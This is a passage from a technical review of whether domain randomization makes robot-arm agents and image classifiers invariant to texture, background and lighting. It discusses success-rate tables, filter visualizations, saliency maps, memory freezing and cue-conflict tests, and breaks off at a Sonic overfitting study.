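Each agent controlled a simulated arm that had to reach a red ball. The agent could move the Fetch arm's gripper up to 5 cm per step in each direction, and the ball lay within a 21 by 31 cm area of a table. The Jaco task was harder because the agent set the speeds of six joints and the ball could be anywhere in a 40 cm cube. The reward was 1 for coming within 10 cm of the ball's centre and 0 otherwise. This margin is generous for the Fetch arm, since a gripper held at ball height in the middle of the area would be within 10 cm of nearly half the possible ball positions.

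The network was small. It processed a 64 by 64 pixel image through two convolutional layers, then a fully connected layer and an LSTM, which carries information from one timestep to the next, before the outputs. Half of the agents also received joint readings (the positions, angles and speeds of the arm's joints), which entered the network after the convolutional layers, while the rest had to locate their arm from the image alone.

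For the randomized agents, the simulator picked new random colours and textures for the robot, table, floor and backdrop at every timestep. The ball stayed red, and the lights, the camera and the shininess of surfaces never changed. Dai and colleagues trained 40 agents, five for each combination of arm, randomization and joint readings. The five agents in each group differed only in their random seeds.

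### Which changes the agents tolerated

All the agents succeeded almost every time under the visual conditions they had trained on. Dai and colleagues then changed the simulator's unrandomized scene in various ways. The table gives average success rates for the agents that received joint readings.

| Test scene | Fetch, not randomized | Fetch, randomized | Jaco, not randomized | Jaco, randomized |
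|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Red cube added | 24.3% | 96.3% | 25.8% | 97.0% |
| Yellow ball added | 87.5% | 99.5% | 45.1% | 98.7% |
| Light dimmed | 32.5% | 98.3% | 58.7% | 44.2% |
| Image noise | 98.8% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 89.6% |
| Reflective table or floor | 57.0% | 98.5% | 61.8% | 94.6% |
| Camera moved 20 cm | 0.0% | 15.3% | 39.9% | 35.6% |
| Robot made invisible | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 91.6% |

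The red cube had the same colour and width as the ball, so the agents could tell them apart only by shape. An agent trained on the plain scene can find the ball by its colour, but under randomization other things are sometimes red too. The argument from intervention predicts the large gains in this row.

These gains look less secure after a follow-up test, in which Dai and colleagues took the best agent of each type and placed the cube at nine different positions. The randomized agents with joint readings succeeded only 49% of the time with Fetch and 46% with Jaco, compared with 35% and 20% for the unrandomized ones. Randomization still helped, but by 14 and 26 percentage points instead of more than 70. Dai and colleagues take the small spread between positions as evidence that the cube's location hardly matters, but they don't explain why the averages are so far below the earlier 96% and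 97%. The original position may have been unusually easy to ignore.

Dimming the light barely affected the randomized Fetch agents, but the randomized Jaco agents did worse in the dark than the unrandomized ones. Moving the camera caused nearly all the Fetch agents and most attempts with Jaco to fail. None of these agents had trained with varied lighting or camera positions.

When the robot was made invisible, only the randomized Jaco agents with joint readings could still reach the ball. Randomization had made the arm's appearance unreliable while the joint readings stayed accurate, so these agents seem to have learned to locate the arm from those readings. Fetch agents that also had randomization and joint readings failed, either because they hadn't learned to do this or because the unfamiliar scene without a robot disrupted them in some other way.

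### Overfitting to random textures

The randomized Jaco agents without joint readings did well on random textures but reached the ball only 65.0% of the time in the plain scene, where unrandomized agents without joint readings succeeded 99.5% of the time. This is surprising because, according to the founding idea of domain randomization, the plain scene should be just one more variation, and an easy one.

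Dai and colleagues tested whether the constant flicker of colours caused the gap by training other agents whose scenes kept one random look for a whole episode. They found the same gap, and conclude that an agent can overfit to randomized visuals. A possible mechanism, which they didn't test, is that random textures make the arm's segments easier to tell apart and the agent comes to rely on that contrast. It would then have trouble with the real Jaco arm, which looks much the same all over. The gap disappeared in agents with joint readings, which fits this explanation because those agents don't need to see the segments.

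Whatever the cause, these agents were not invariant to the change from random textures to plain ones. Their performance depended on it.

### What the filters respond to

Dai and colleagues used feature visualization to see what activates each convolutional filter. The technique had produced only clouds of colour in CoinRun, but it worked better here. In the first layer, randomized agents had more high-contrast, edge-like patterns, while unrandomized agents had simpler and more colourful ones. In the second layer, many of the randomized agents' filters produced something like the red ball with a blue-green surround, while many of the unrandomized Fetch agents' filters produced plain red.

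A ball detector is a more useful feature than a redness detector, because it still works when other things are red. This supports the claim that varied training makes features more general. It is weaker support for the claim that varied training makes them more interpretable, since a redness detector is as easy to name as a ball detector. The agents that coped best with most of the visual changes also fit the diversity hypothesis badly. In the Jaco agent trained with randomization and given joint readings, several first-layer filters looked dead and the second-layer filters showed no particular pattern. When Dai and colleagues removed one of the nearly black filters, the agent's success rate fell from 81% to 72%, so the filter had a function that its picture didn't reveal.

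For a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's eye, they treated each filter as a small image and split it into waves of different widths and directions. If each wave has a share *s* of the filter's total power, the power spectral entropy is

entropy = − sum over all waves of *s* × log *s*

A filter made of regular stripes has nearly all its power in a few waves, so its entropy is low. In an 8 by 8 filter, the entropy is log 2 (0.69) for the simplest stripes and log 64 (4.16) when all 64 waves have equal power, as they roughly do before training. Entropy does not detect patterns confined to one corner of a filter, because these also spread their power over many waves.

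Randomized agents had filters with lower entropy, and so more spatial structure, but mostly in the first layer, where the cumulative entropy distributions of randomized and non-randomized agents differed by up to 25 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the second layer. The randomized agents' weights were clearly larger in the second layer (a difference of up to 29 points) but hardly changed in the first (7 points). Dai and colleagues report very small p-values for these differences, but the p-values overstate the evidence because the tests pooled every filter from every agent, and filters from the same agent are not independent.

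More structure in the first layer means that randomization changed even the earliest stage of the network's image processing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that randomization only teaches the last step to ignore texture. The first-layer result is consistent with what Kirichenko and colleagues found when they retrained only the last layer on stylized images.

### Removing units and resetting layers

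Dai and colleagues switched off each convolutional channel in turn to test whether randomization made representations more redundant, as they had expected, so that losing any single unit would matter less. They measured success in the plain scene and with image noise. Removing a channel barely affected the Fetch agents in either condition. The effect varied among the Jaco agents, and a few first-layer channels were very important to them, but the randomized agents tolerated the loss no better than the others. They scored higher under noise only because their scores were higher before any channel was removed. Removing a channel sometimes improved an agent's score, but only when the agent was tested outside its training conditions.

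None of the three views makes a firm prediction about redundancy, so this result doesn't decide between them. But it is a reason not to use "cleaner" loosely, as if a robust network must also have a robust internal design.

The researchers also reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. Resetting a layer to its state from the early or middle part of training harmed randomized agents more than unrandomized ones, so the randomized agents' layers had kept learning useful things for longer.

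In the Fetch agents, resetting the final layer to its untrained, random weights barely reduced performance. This counts against the idea that the network keeps texture information and cancels it at the final step, as in the red-ball example. If random weights work about as well as trained ones, the final layer has not learned to cancel texture. Training might have adapted the earlier layers' activations to those random weights, but then the important change is still in the earlier layers.

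### Saliency maps that disagree with behaviour

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that affect a network's output. Dai and colleagues made theirs by covering a small circle of the image, measuring how much the output changed, and repeating this for every position. They first blurred the circle, as earlier researchers had done, but some agents responded to the blur as if it were the target. Replacing the circle with the matching patch of an average image worked better.

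At first sight, the maps tell a simple story. The unrandomized Fetch agents responded to the added cube or yellow ball, and the randomized ones mostly ignored them. The details don't agree with the success rates, however:

- Among the randomized Fetch agents, the one with joint readings responded to the red cube and the one without them did not. Yet adding the cube cost the agents with joint readings only 3 points of success and the others 7.
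- Among the unrandomized Jaco agents, the one without joint readings responded strongly to the cube and the one with them hardly at all. Both types lost more than 70 points.
- The map for the randomized Fetch agent with joint readings showed no reliance on the sight of the gripper, but such agents succeeded only 2.3% of the time when the robot was invisible.

Some of this mismatch may come from comparing the map of the best agent of each type with the average success of five agents. But a later paper, *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026), found a similar mismatch when it compared three kinds of policy that copy demonstrations. In three example scenes, the saliency maps of the policy without memory made the most sense to people. The two policies that used earlier frames had less sensible maps but coped better with changed backgrounds.

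Saliency maps are therefore poor evidence that randomization makes a network easier to understand, because a map can look cleaner while the behaviour gets worse, or messier while the behaviour improves.

### Why randomized agents needed their memory

Dai and colleagues froze an agent's memory by replacing the memory layer's contents at every step with their average over normal episodes. The agent could still see the current image but could no longer use information from earlier ones. The table shows success in the plain scene before and after freezing.

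| Agent | Not randomized | Randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | 100.0% → 98.8% | 98.3% → 65.8% |
| Fetch, with joint readings | 100.0% → 99.0% | 99.7% → 83.8% |
| Jaco, camera only | 99.5% → 91.9% | 65.0% → 42.2% |
| Jaco, with joint readings | 99.5% → 94.3% | 99.1% → 74.6% |

The difference is large and appears in all four pairs, making it one of the study's firmest results. Arulkumaran, one of the study's two lead authors, concludes in the doctoral thesis *Sample efficiency, transfer learning and interpretability for deep reinforcement learning* (2020) that all the randomized agents appear to integrate information over time.

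These agents more likely used their memory to average estimates of the ball's position than to identify their current conditions and adapt to them. The result appears to support the view that networks with memory do the latter, but the colours changed at every step, so these agents had no lasting appearance to identify. If random textures make the agent's estimate of the ball's position too high in one frame and too low in the next, combining four frames with independent errors halves the typical error. Old estimates remain useful because the ball doesn't move during an episode.

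Two other findings support averaging. Among the randomized agents, those that had to find their own arm in the image lost a larger share of their successes than those with joint readings (33% versus 16% for Fetch, and 35% versus 25% for Jaco), as one would expect if memory compensates for uncertain vision. *Learning to Manipulate Object Collections Using Grounded State Representations* (2019), which trained a robot to push groups of objects, also reports this kind of uncertainty. With randomized visuals, the network's image-based estimates of the scene became noisy and varied even when the scene stayed the same. The policy learned its task under randomization only when the critic instead used estimates based on the simulator's true state.

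If estimates fluctuate with the textures, the layers that produce them are not invariant to texture. Averaging would then compensate for the remaining variation, a much simpler method than recognising the conditions. *VIRAL* (2025), a system for humanoid robots trained with randomized visuals, also did better with a history of frames than with a single frame, and better still with a longer history. This is only mild support for that explanation, because history can help a walking robot for other reasons, such as when objects pass out of view.

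The memory layer needed little training. In nearly all the agents, Dai and colleagues could reset it to its initial random weights without hurting performance much. Even an untrained memory layer mixes earlier inputs into its current state, which seems to have been enough for the task.

### How far the activations overlapped

The study's most quoted result is that randomization produces more "entangled" (overlapping) representations, which Arulkumaran interprets as invariance to the randomized nuisance factors. The table gives entanglement scores for three layers, first without randomization and then with it.

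| Agent | First convolutional layer | Fully connected layer | Memory layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.68 → 0.92 |
| Fetch, with joint readings | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 1.15 |
| Jaco, camera only | 0.14 → 0.41 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| Jaco, with joint readings | 0.11 → 0.65 | 0.43 → 1.21 | 0.66 → 1.37 |

The score rises with randomization in every case, including in the second convolutional layer, and it tends to rise from layer to layer. At a score of 0.66, about 52% of a typical point's total closeness is to points from its own test scene. At 1.37, the share is about 25%. If seven equally common scenes were mixed at random, the share would be 14% and the score about 1.9, so the best randomized agents were noticeably short of full overlap.

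This is the study's strongest evidence that randomization produces invariance. Dai and colleagues also interpret it as invariance, which they contrast with the possibility that the agents find different strategies for different visual conditions. There are several reasons to be cautious about the scores.

The test scenes differed in added objects, light, noise, reflections and camera position. None changed the textures of the table, floor or robot, which the randomization had varied. The scores therefore suggest that the agents' invariance extended to some changes they had not trained on. They don't show whether the agents still encoded those textures.

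The joint readings also complicate the comparison because they are the same in the dark as in the light. A network that gives them more weight will have more overlapping activations in its later layers even if its vision hasn't changed. The randomized Jaco agents with joint readings could reach the ball with an invisible arm, so they clearly gave those readings a lot of weight, and they have the highest scores. In the Jaco agents without joint readings, scores in the deeper layers rose only from 0.52 to 0.55 and from 0.68 to 0.73. Differences that small could be chance, since no spread between seeds is reported. The rise in the first convolutional layer can't come from joint readings, because these enter the network later.

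An agent's success also affects the score, because the activations apparently came from the agents' own test episodes. An agent that fails in the dark moves its arm to different places and so sees different images, which makes its activations differ more. Showing every agent the same arm and ball positions in each test scene would remove this problem.

Overlap between activations is not always desirable. In plots for the Jaco agents with joint readings, activations for scenes with a moved camera overlapped with those for ordinary scenes, whether or not the agents were trained with randomization. Those agents succeeded less than 40% of the time after the camera moved. The network probably processed each shifted image as an ordinary scene with the ball somewhere else, so the arm reached for the wrong place. To correct for the camera, the network would have had to detect the shift, and its activations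 would then have differed.

### What a flat plot can hide

Dai and colleagues computed the scores after reducing each layer's activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. This reduction can discard a lot of information. If the ball's position changes the activations a lot and the texture changes them a little in a separate direction, points for different textures will mix on the plane, even though a probe could still recover the texture from the full activations. Computing the same score on the full activations would keep every direction, but it could also miss such a small difference.

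Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed this in much larger networks in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*. They trained robot policies on a few real demonstrations mixed with many simulated ones. With suitable mixtures, the activations for simulated and real scenes overlapped well in two-dimensional plots. However, a two-layer probe still distinguished them almost 100% of the time in every setting.

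In those policies the leftover information was useful, because simulated and real objects behaved differently and so required different actions. When Lei and colleagues made two simulators look alike but gave them different physics, success on two of three tasks was lower than when the simulators also looked different. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) likewise reports that probes could separate simulation from reality and that success was lower once the visual differences were gone. Visual information would not have been useful in this way to Dai and colleagues' agents, since their physics never changed. These results therefore show only that overlapping plots can't rule out that the agents kept this information, not that they did keep it.

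Separation on a plot is better evidence than overlap, because if activations for two backgrounds form separate groups, the network must encode the background. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (Slaoui, Clements and colleagues, 2019) reports such separation in a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart in front of a coloured background. In one agent, trained on backgrounds whose colour changed from episode to episode, the last hidden layer clearly separated pink backgrounds from green ones. In another, trained on very dark and very light backgrounds, that layer separated the dark from the light.

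This seems to contradict Dai and colleagues, but the comparisons are different. Dai and colleagues compared randomized agents with unrandomized ones. Slaoui and colleagues mainly compared a randomized agent with one trained explicitly to give the same activations for every background. Their one set of figures for all three kinds of agent is the standard deviation of the estimated future reward when only the background changes:

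| Agent | Standard deviation across backgrounds |
|---|---|
| One background only | 10.1 |
| Randomized backgrounds | 6.2 |
| Trained for the same activations on every background | 3.7 |

Randomization removed about 39% of the variation, so both studies could be right. A randomized agent may be more invariant than an unrandomized one but still far from invariant.

Slaoui and colleagues also illustrate why some dependence on irrelevant features can remain after training with randomization. An agent has to cross a 3 by 3 grid by either of two equally good paths, and it receives an irrelevant number, +5 or −5. Agents trained with both numbers took the same path for both in only 86% of cases. The other agents chose their path based on the number, which didn't reduce their reward. Reward gives an agent no reason to use an irrelevant feature such as wallpaper, but also no reason to ignore it when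 several actions are equally good.

### No test of disentanglement

The study doesn't show whether the agents' units represented different factors separately. Dai and colleagues did not train probes for the ball's coordinates or the joint angles, or measure how many units encoded each. A network whose units mixed all of these could have produced every result above. They could have computed a score such as D for the 40 agents, because the simulator records the true values. The task also has few factors to separate, since with one ball, a fixed camera and no obstacles, the agent needs only the positions of the ball and the arm. A network with two convolutional layers may also represent these positions quite differently from the large pretrained networks in current robots.

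Researchers now have better tools for those larger networks. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) combines sparse autoencoders with tests that hold a single feature at a high value to see whether a robot policy uses it. Applying this method to matched policies trained with and without randomization could show whether randomization reduces the number of features for lighting and texture, or keeps those features but stops them from affecting the robot's movements.

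As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Dai and colleagues' comparison on a modern robot. Recent work on randomized and unrandomized policies has mostly measured success rates, as *VLK* did for walking. In *VIRAL*, switching off all visual randomization cut success by 35% relative to the full system. Projects like these already train both versions of the same policy, so much of the work needed to repeat the study is already done.

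## Whether image classifiers stop relying on texture and background

Researchers have measured reliance on appearance most closely in image classifiers, which are easier to test than robots. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks such as ResNet-50, which newer models have since outperformed. These experiments suggest that randomizing a cue makes a network rely on it less, but doesn't necessarily reduce its reliance on other cues.

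### The cue-conflict test

A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two by making images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories using style transfer, which applies the surface patterns of one picture to another while roughly keeping the second picture's layout. They then showed the images to people and to networks trained on ImageNet.

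The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%.

To change this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting each photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. The style is unrelated to the label, so this is close to an intervention on texture. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images scored 81%.

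The repainting removed most of the useful local detail. Networks limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among their top five predictions for 70% of ordinary photographs, but when trained and tested on stylized images, they did so for only 10% of them. The full ResNet-50 reached 79% on stylized images after the same training.

Giving up texture made predictions less accurate, as in the two-cue regression. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image brought it back up to 74.6% but lost most of the gain in shape answers, since texture is still informative in half of the training data.

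### Ordinary augmentation also shifts the balance

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested ResNet-50 with image alterations less extreme than paintings. Each row of the table adds to the row above it. The shape and texture columns give the percentage of all cue-conflict images that the network labelled by that cue.

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape score | ImageNet accuracy |
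|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colours distorted | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur and noise added | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Larger crops | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations more frequent, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The network's shape answers more than tripled, so its shape score rose partly because it became better at using shape, not only because it got worse at recognising texture.

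Random cropping had the opposite effect, making the network rely more on texture. ResNet-50 scored 19.5% with the usual random crops and 28.4% with crops taken from the centre of the picture. Hermann and colleagues suggest that random crops often cut off part of an object's outline, which makes shape less dependable than texture.

### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much classifiers rely on backgrounds, using nine broad ImageNet classes such as dogs, birds and fish. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture of the same class or from a picture of a random class. Both versions have the same pasting artefacts, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of a misleading background. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random-class ones, a gap of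 6 points. A ResNet-50 trained only on the nine classes had a gap of 14.3 points.

They then trained a network on the images with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than a network trained on the unaltered ones. When shown backgrounds alone, it got 15% right, barely better than the 11% expected from guessing, while networks trained on ordinary images of the nine classes got over 40%. The network trained on random backgrounds was again less accurate on ordinary images, where the background is a real clue.

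The 15% figure comes from the network's outputs rather than a probe, so it shows how little the network used the background but not how much background information its layers encoded.

### Varying shape, texture and background separately

Stylized-ImageNet randomizes texture and leaves each object in its usual surroundings. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, wanted control over each factor, as a simulator has, but for photographs. They trained one image generator to produce an object's outline, another its texture and a third its background. A fixed formula combines them at each pixel:

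image = mask × texture + (1 − mask) × background

The mask is close to 1 inside the outline and close to 0 outside it. Because each generator gets its own random label, the result can be a mushroom shape with the texture of a barrel in front of a grey whale. Sauer and Geiger describe domain randomization as an instance of the same idea.

The network was a ResNet-50 with three final parts, or heads, and was trained on a mixture of ordinary and generated images. One head predicted the shape, one the texture and one the background. The table compares this network with others. The network's shape score is for the shape head alone, and its other figures are for the three heads combined.

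| Training images | Shape score | Background gap | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4% | 7.3 points | 76.1% |
| Stylized | 81.4% | 9.4 points | 60.2% |
| Ordinary and stylized | 34.7% | 7.4 points | 74.6% |
| Ordinary and generated | 54.8% | 3.3 points | 74.0% |

Training on random textures greatly reduced classifiers' reliance on texture but did not reduce their reliance on backgrounds. The argument from intervention implies this result, since a repainted meadow is still recognisable as a meadow and still tends to have a cow in it. Reliance on backgrounds fell only when the training images varied the background independently of the object.

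The texture head had a shape score of 16.7% and the shape head had one of 54.8%, although both take their input from the same shared layers. Those layers must therefore have kept both shape and texture cues, and each head learned which to use. This is expected, because the training required answers from all three heads.

### How much of each layer follows shape or texture

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, looked inside ResNet-50 with pairs of stylized images. Some pairs showed the same photograph in two textures, and others showed different objects in the same texture. If a unit's activations correlate strongly across pairs of the first kind, the unit follows shape, and if they correlate across pairs of the second kind, it follows texture. For a correlation ρ, the information that the two activations share is at least

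−½ log(1 − ρ²)

if each activation has a Gaussian distribution. The researchers added up the correlations for each factor and converted the totals into shares of the layer, with the remainder going to everything else. The table follows the network's five stages, from the earliest layers to the last ones before the final classification.

| Stage | Shape, ordinary training | Shape, stylized training | Texture, ordinary training | Texture, stylized training |
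|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 40.2% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 14.8% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 17.7% | 37.9% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 26.2% | 33.8% | 23.3% |

Random textures changed the representation in the last two stages (4 and 5) and left the first three almost unchanged. This fits the earlier finding that retraining only the last layer on stylized images achieves little, because both stages come before that layer. It also fits the evidence that early layers keep information about augmentation. It is less consistent with the results for Dai and colleagues' robot-arm agents, whose first-layer filters changed. But their network had only two convolutional layers, so any change had to happen early, and filters can also change without altering these shares.

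The percentages aren't literal counts of units. A network that sees only 9-pixel patches, and so can't see the outline of anything large, still gets a shape share of 13.5%. Differences between networks are therefore more informative than the absolute percentages. Even so, the texture share is still considerable after stylized training, and nothing in these results suggests that the texture information disappeared.

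A second test supports the same conclusion. Islam and colleagues froze each network and trained a small add-on to mark which pixels belong to an object. They scored how well the marked pixels overlapped with the true outline, out of 100.

| Network trained on | Ordinary photographs | Stylized photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 79.8 | 45.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 76.4 | 60.3 |

The network trained on random textures handled new textures better, but its score still fell by 16 points. A representation fully invariant to style would have lost much less, unless the repainting had blurred the outlines. The network was also slightly worse at outlining objects in ordinary photographs, despite its larger share for shape, so a network can evidently prefer shape when naming objects without encoding shape more precisely.

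The ordinary network already contained a good deal of shape information. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on a late layer of a ResNet-50. The probes identified the shape in 66% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 81%, while guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In AlexNet, an older network, shape was easier to read than texture from the convolutional layers, although the network's outputs matched the texture more often than the shape.

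### Does shape make a network robust, or does variety?

Geirhos and colleagues found that their network trained on stylized images also tolerated most kinds of image distortion better than the ordinary network, but not blur. They attributed this to its reliance on shape, but the huge variety of styles in its training images might alone have made it robust.

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) designed training images that separate the two explanations. Edge maps, which are white-on-black line drawings made from photographs, contain shape without texture or variety of style. Stylized edges add the variety. Blending stylized edges with the original photograph keeps the variety but restores the natural texture. The researchers trained a smaller ResNet on 20 ImageNet classes, using each kind of image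 first and then mixing in ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The last column averages over 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and frost.

| Extra training images | Shape answers out of 100 | Texture answers out of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
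| Stylized edges | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Stylized edges blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Variety of style seems to be the main cause of the robustness, and the preference for shape mostly a by-product. The edge-map network did 16 points worse than the stylized one, when it should have done better if reliance on shape produced robustness. Training on blended images gave the best robustness but fairly few shape answers. These results are encouraging for domain randomization as a practical method, but they undermine the popular explanation that it works by making networks rely on shape.

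The edge-map network's first-layer filters looked more like edge detectors than those of the ordinary or stylized networks, yet the edge-map network was no more robust to corruption than the ordinary one. The edge-like filters in Dai and colleagues' randomized agents are therefore not by themselves a sign of robustness.

Mummadi and colleagues then tested how much of an ordinary network has to change for it to give more shape answers. They froze everything except the normalization layers, which multiply each channel by one learned number and add another, and trained only those numbers on stylized photographs. Shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400, compared with 144 for a network trained on stylized photographs from the start. The comparison is rough because the training schedules differed, but about four fifths of the increase from 63 to 144 required no new filters. They conclude that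 ordinary networks learn shape features but give them little weight.

This result falls between two of the views about randomization. The network doesn't need wholly new features, which supports the view that randomization changes how the network uses information. But the reweighting of existing features has to happen throughout the network, and by the last stages it has changed what the representation mostly contains.

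### When reliance moves to another cue

Randomizing one cue can increase reliance on another, though the carton watermarks were weak evidence of this. Li and colleagues built a clearer test, UrbanCars, in which a network must tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a network loses when one or both of these cues do not match the type of car.

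| Training method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Reweighting to balance the background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Reweighting to balance the object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Reweighting to balance both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Augmentation that alters the cues | 16.0 | none | 19.4 |
| A separate last layer for each alteration | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

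Reweighting gives more influence to the groups of images on which the network does worst. When it balanced only one cue, the loss from the other cue more than doubled. The ordinary network's 69-point loss also shows that testing cues one at a time can be misleading, because the network can use either cue to make up for the other.

The augmentation row is the closest to domain randomization, and there the loss from unusual backgrounds hardly rose. The effect was also small on ImageNet when Li and colleagues retrained the last layer on repainted photographs. The background gap grew from 5.2 to 5.7 points, and the accuracy gain on cartons from adding a watermark grew from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures. Shifting reliance is a real danger, but these results show it mainly for reweighting.

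The last row is Li and colleagues' method, which trains a separate final layer on shared features for each kind of alteration and uses another classifier to weight their outputs for each image. The method requires knowing the misleading cues in advance, which is rarely possible with photographs. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing the known cues can lead a model to exploit others that nobody has identified. Practitioners increasingly use generative models to replace backgrounds or remove watermarks, but *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that any such set of edits covers only some of the cues in real data.

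### Two tests that disagree about the same network

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original claim of texture bias. In cue-conflict images, the texture fills the background as well as the object, and it often includes colour and small pieces of shape. Participants in the original experiment also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

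Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with an edge-preserving filter, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, 83% without the overall outline, and 28% when the parts were broken up too. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape.

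Both tests can give correct results for the same network, even if the results seem to conflict. Suppose a network adds up points for each category, and that in a photograph of a cat the shape is worth 3 points and the fur 4. The cue-conflict test measures which cue wins when they disagree. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" wins by 4 to 3, and the network classifies by texture every time. The suppression test measures whether the network can classify images without one of the cues. If a filter removes the fur and puts nothing in its place, "cat" wins by 3 to 0, and the network loses no accuracy.

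The suppression test has its own weakness, because it removes more of the shape than of the texture. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. This imbalance must account for some of the difference between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, as they acknowledge. They have shown that ResNet-50 needs more than fine texture, but not that texture matters little to it.

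The dispute matters less for randomization than the papers' titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, so it can't show whether training on random textures reduces reliance on texture under their test. The rise from 22% to 81% compares two networks on the same images. Faults in those images make it doubtful what "texture" means there, but the two networks still behaved differently on them.

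Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches, and the shape score in particular. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that networks choosing from all of ImageNet's labels recognised the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images and scores each by how high the network ranks the right label. The effects of training methods meant to strengthen the use of shape appeared consistently on this test but only partly on the cue-conflict test.

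### Newer vision models

Burgert and colleagues also tested more recent designs. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each one kept.

| Tested on the same images | Outline disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, conventional training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
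| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The two ResNet-50 rows are the most informative because the networks share a design and differ only in training. Modern training includes stronger augmentation, but also more regularization and longer schedules, so the difference can't all be credited to augmentation. Some modern augmentations also resemble the shuffling test, which could make networks trained with them look better than they are. CLIP, which learned from images and captions, comes closest to people.

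A classifier that tolerates the loss of a cue can still be swayed by a misleading one. In Li and colleagues' 2022 tests, adding a watermark raised CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 points, compared with 34 for a similar network trained on ImageNet. They suggest that CLIP's training data contain many cartons with watermarks. Another model, pretrained on 3.6 billion images and given a new last layer, handled paintings and other renderings of objects far better than an ImageNet-trained network did, but its background gap was larger, at 10.4 points compared with 5.4.

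## Whether robots and game agents stop relying on appearance

An agent's actions, unlike a classifier's answers, determine what it sees next, so it can learn to use scenery as a cue simply because the scenery changes as it makes progress. Experiments with games and robots show that varied training can make agents much less dependent on the factors it varies, often even when the specific colours or backgrounds are new to them. The evidence that it protects them against other kinds of change is weaker.

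### Scenery that tracks progress

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found such a cue in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. They rewarded agents for moving right through 47 levels and then tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard, and also the clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as the character runs forwards.

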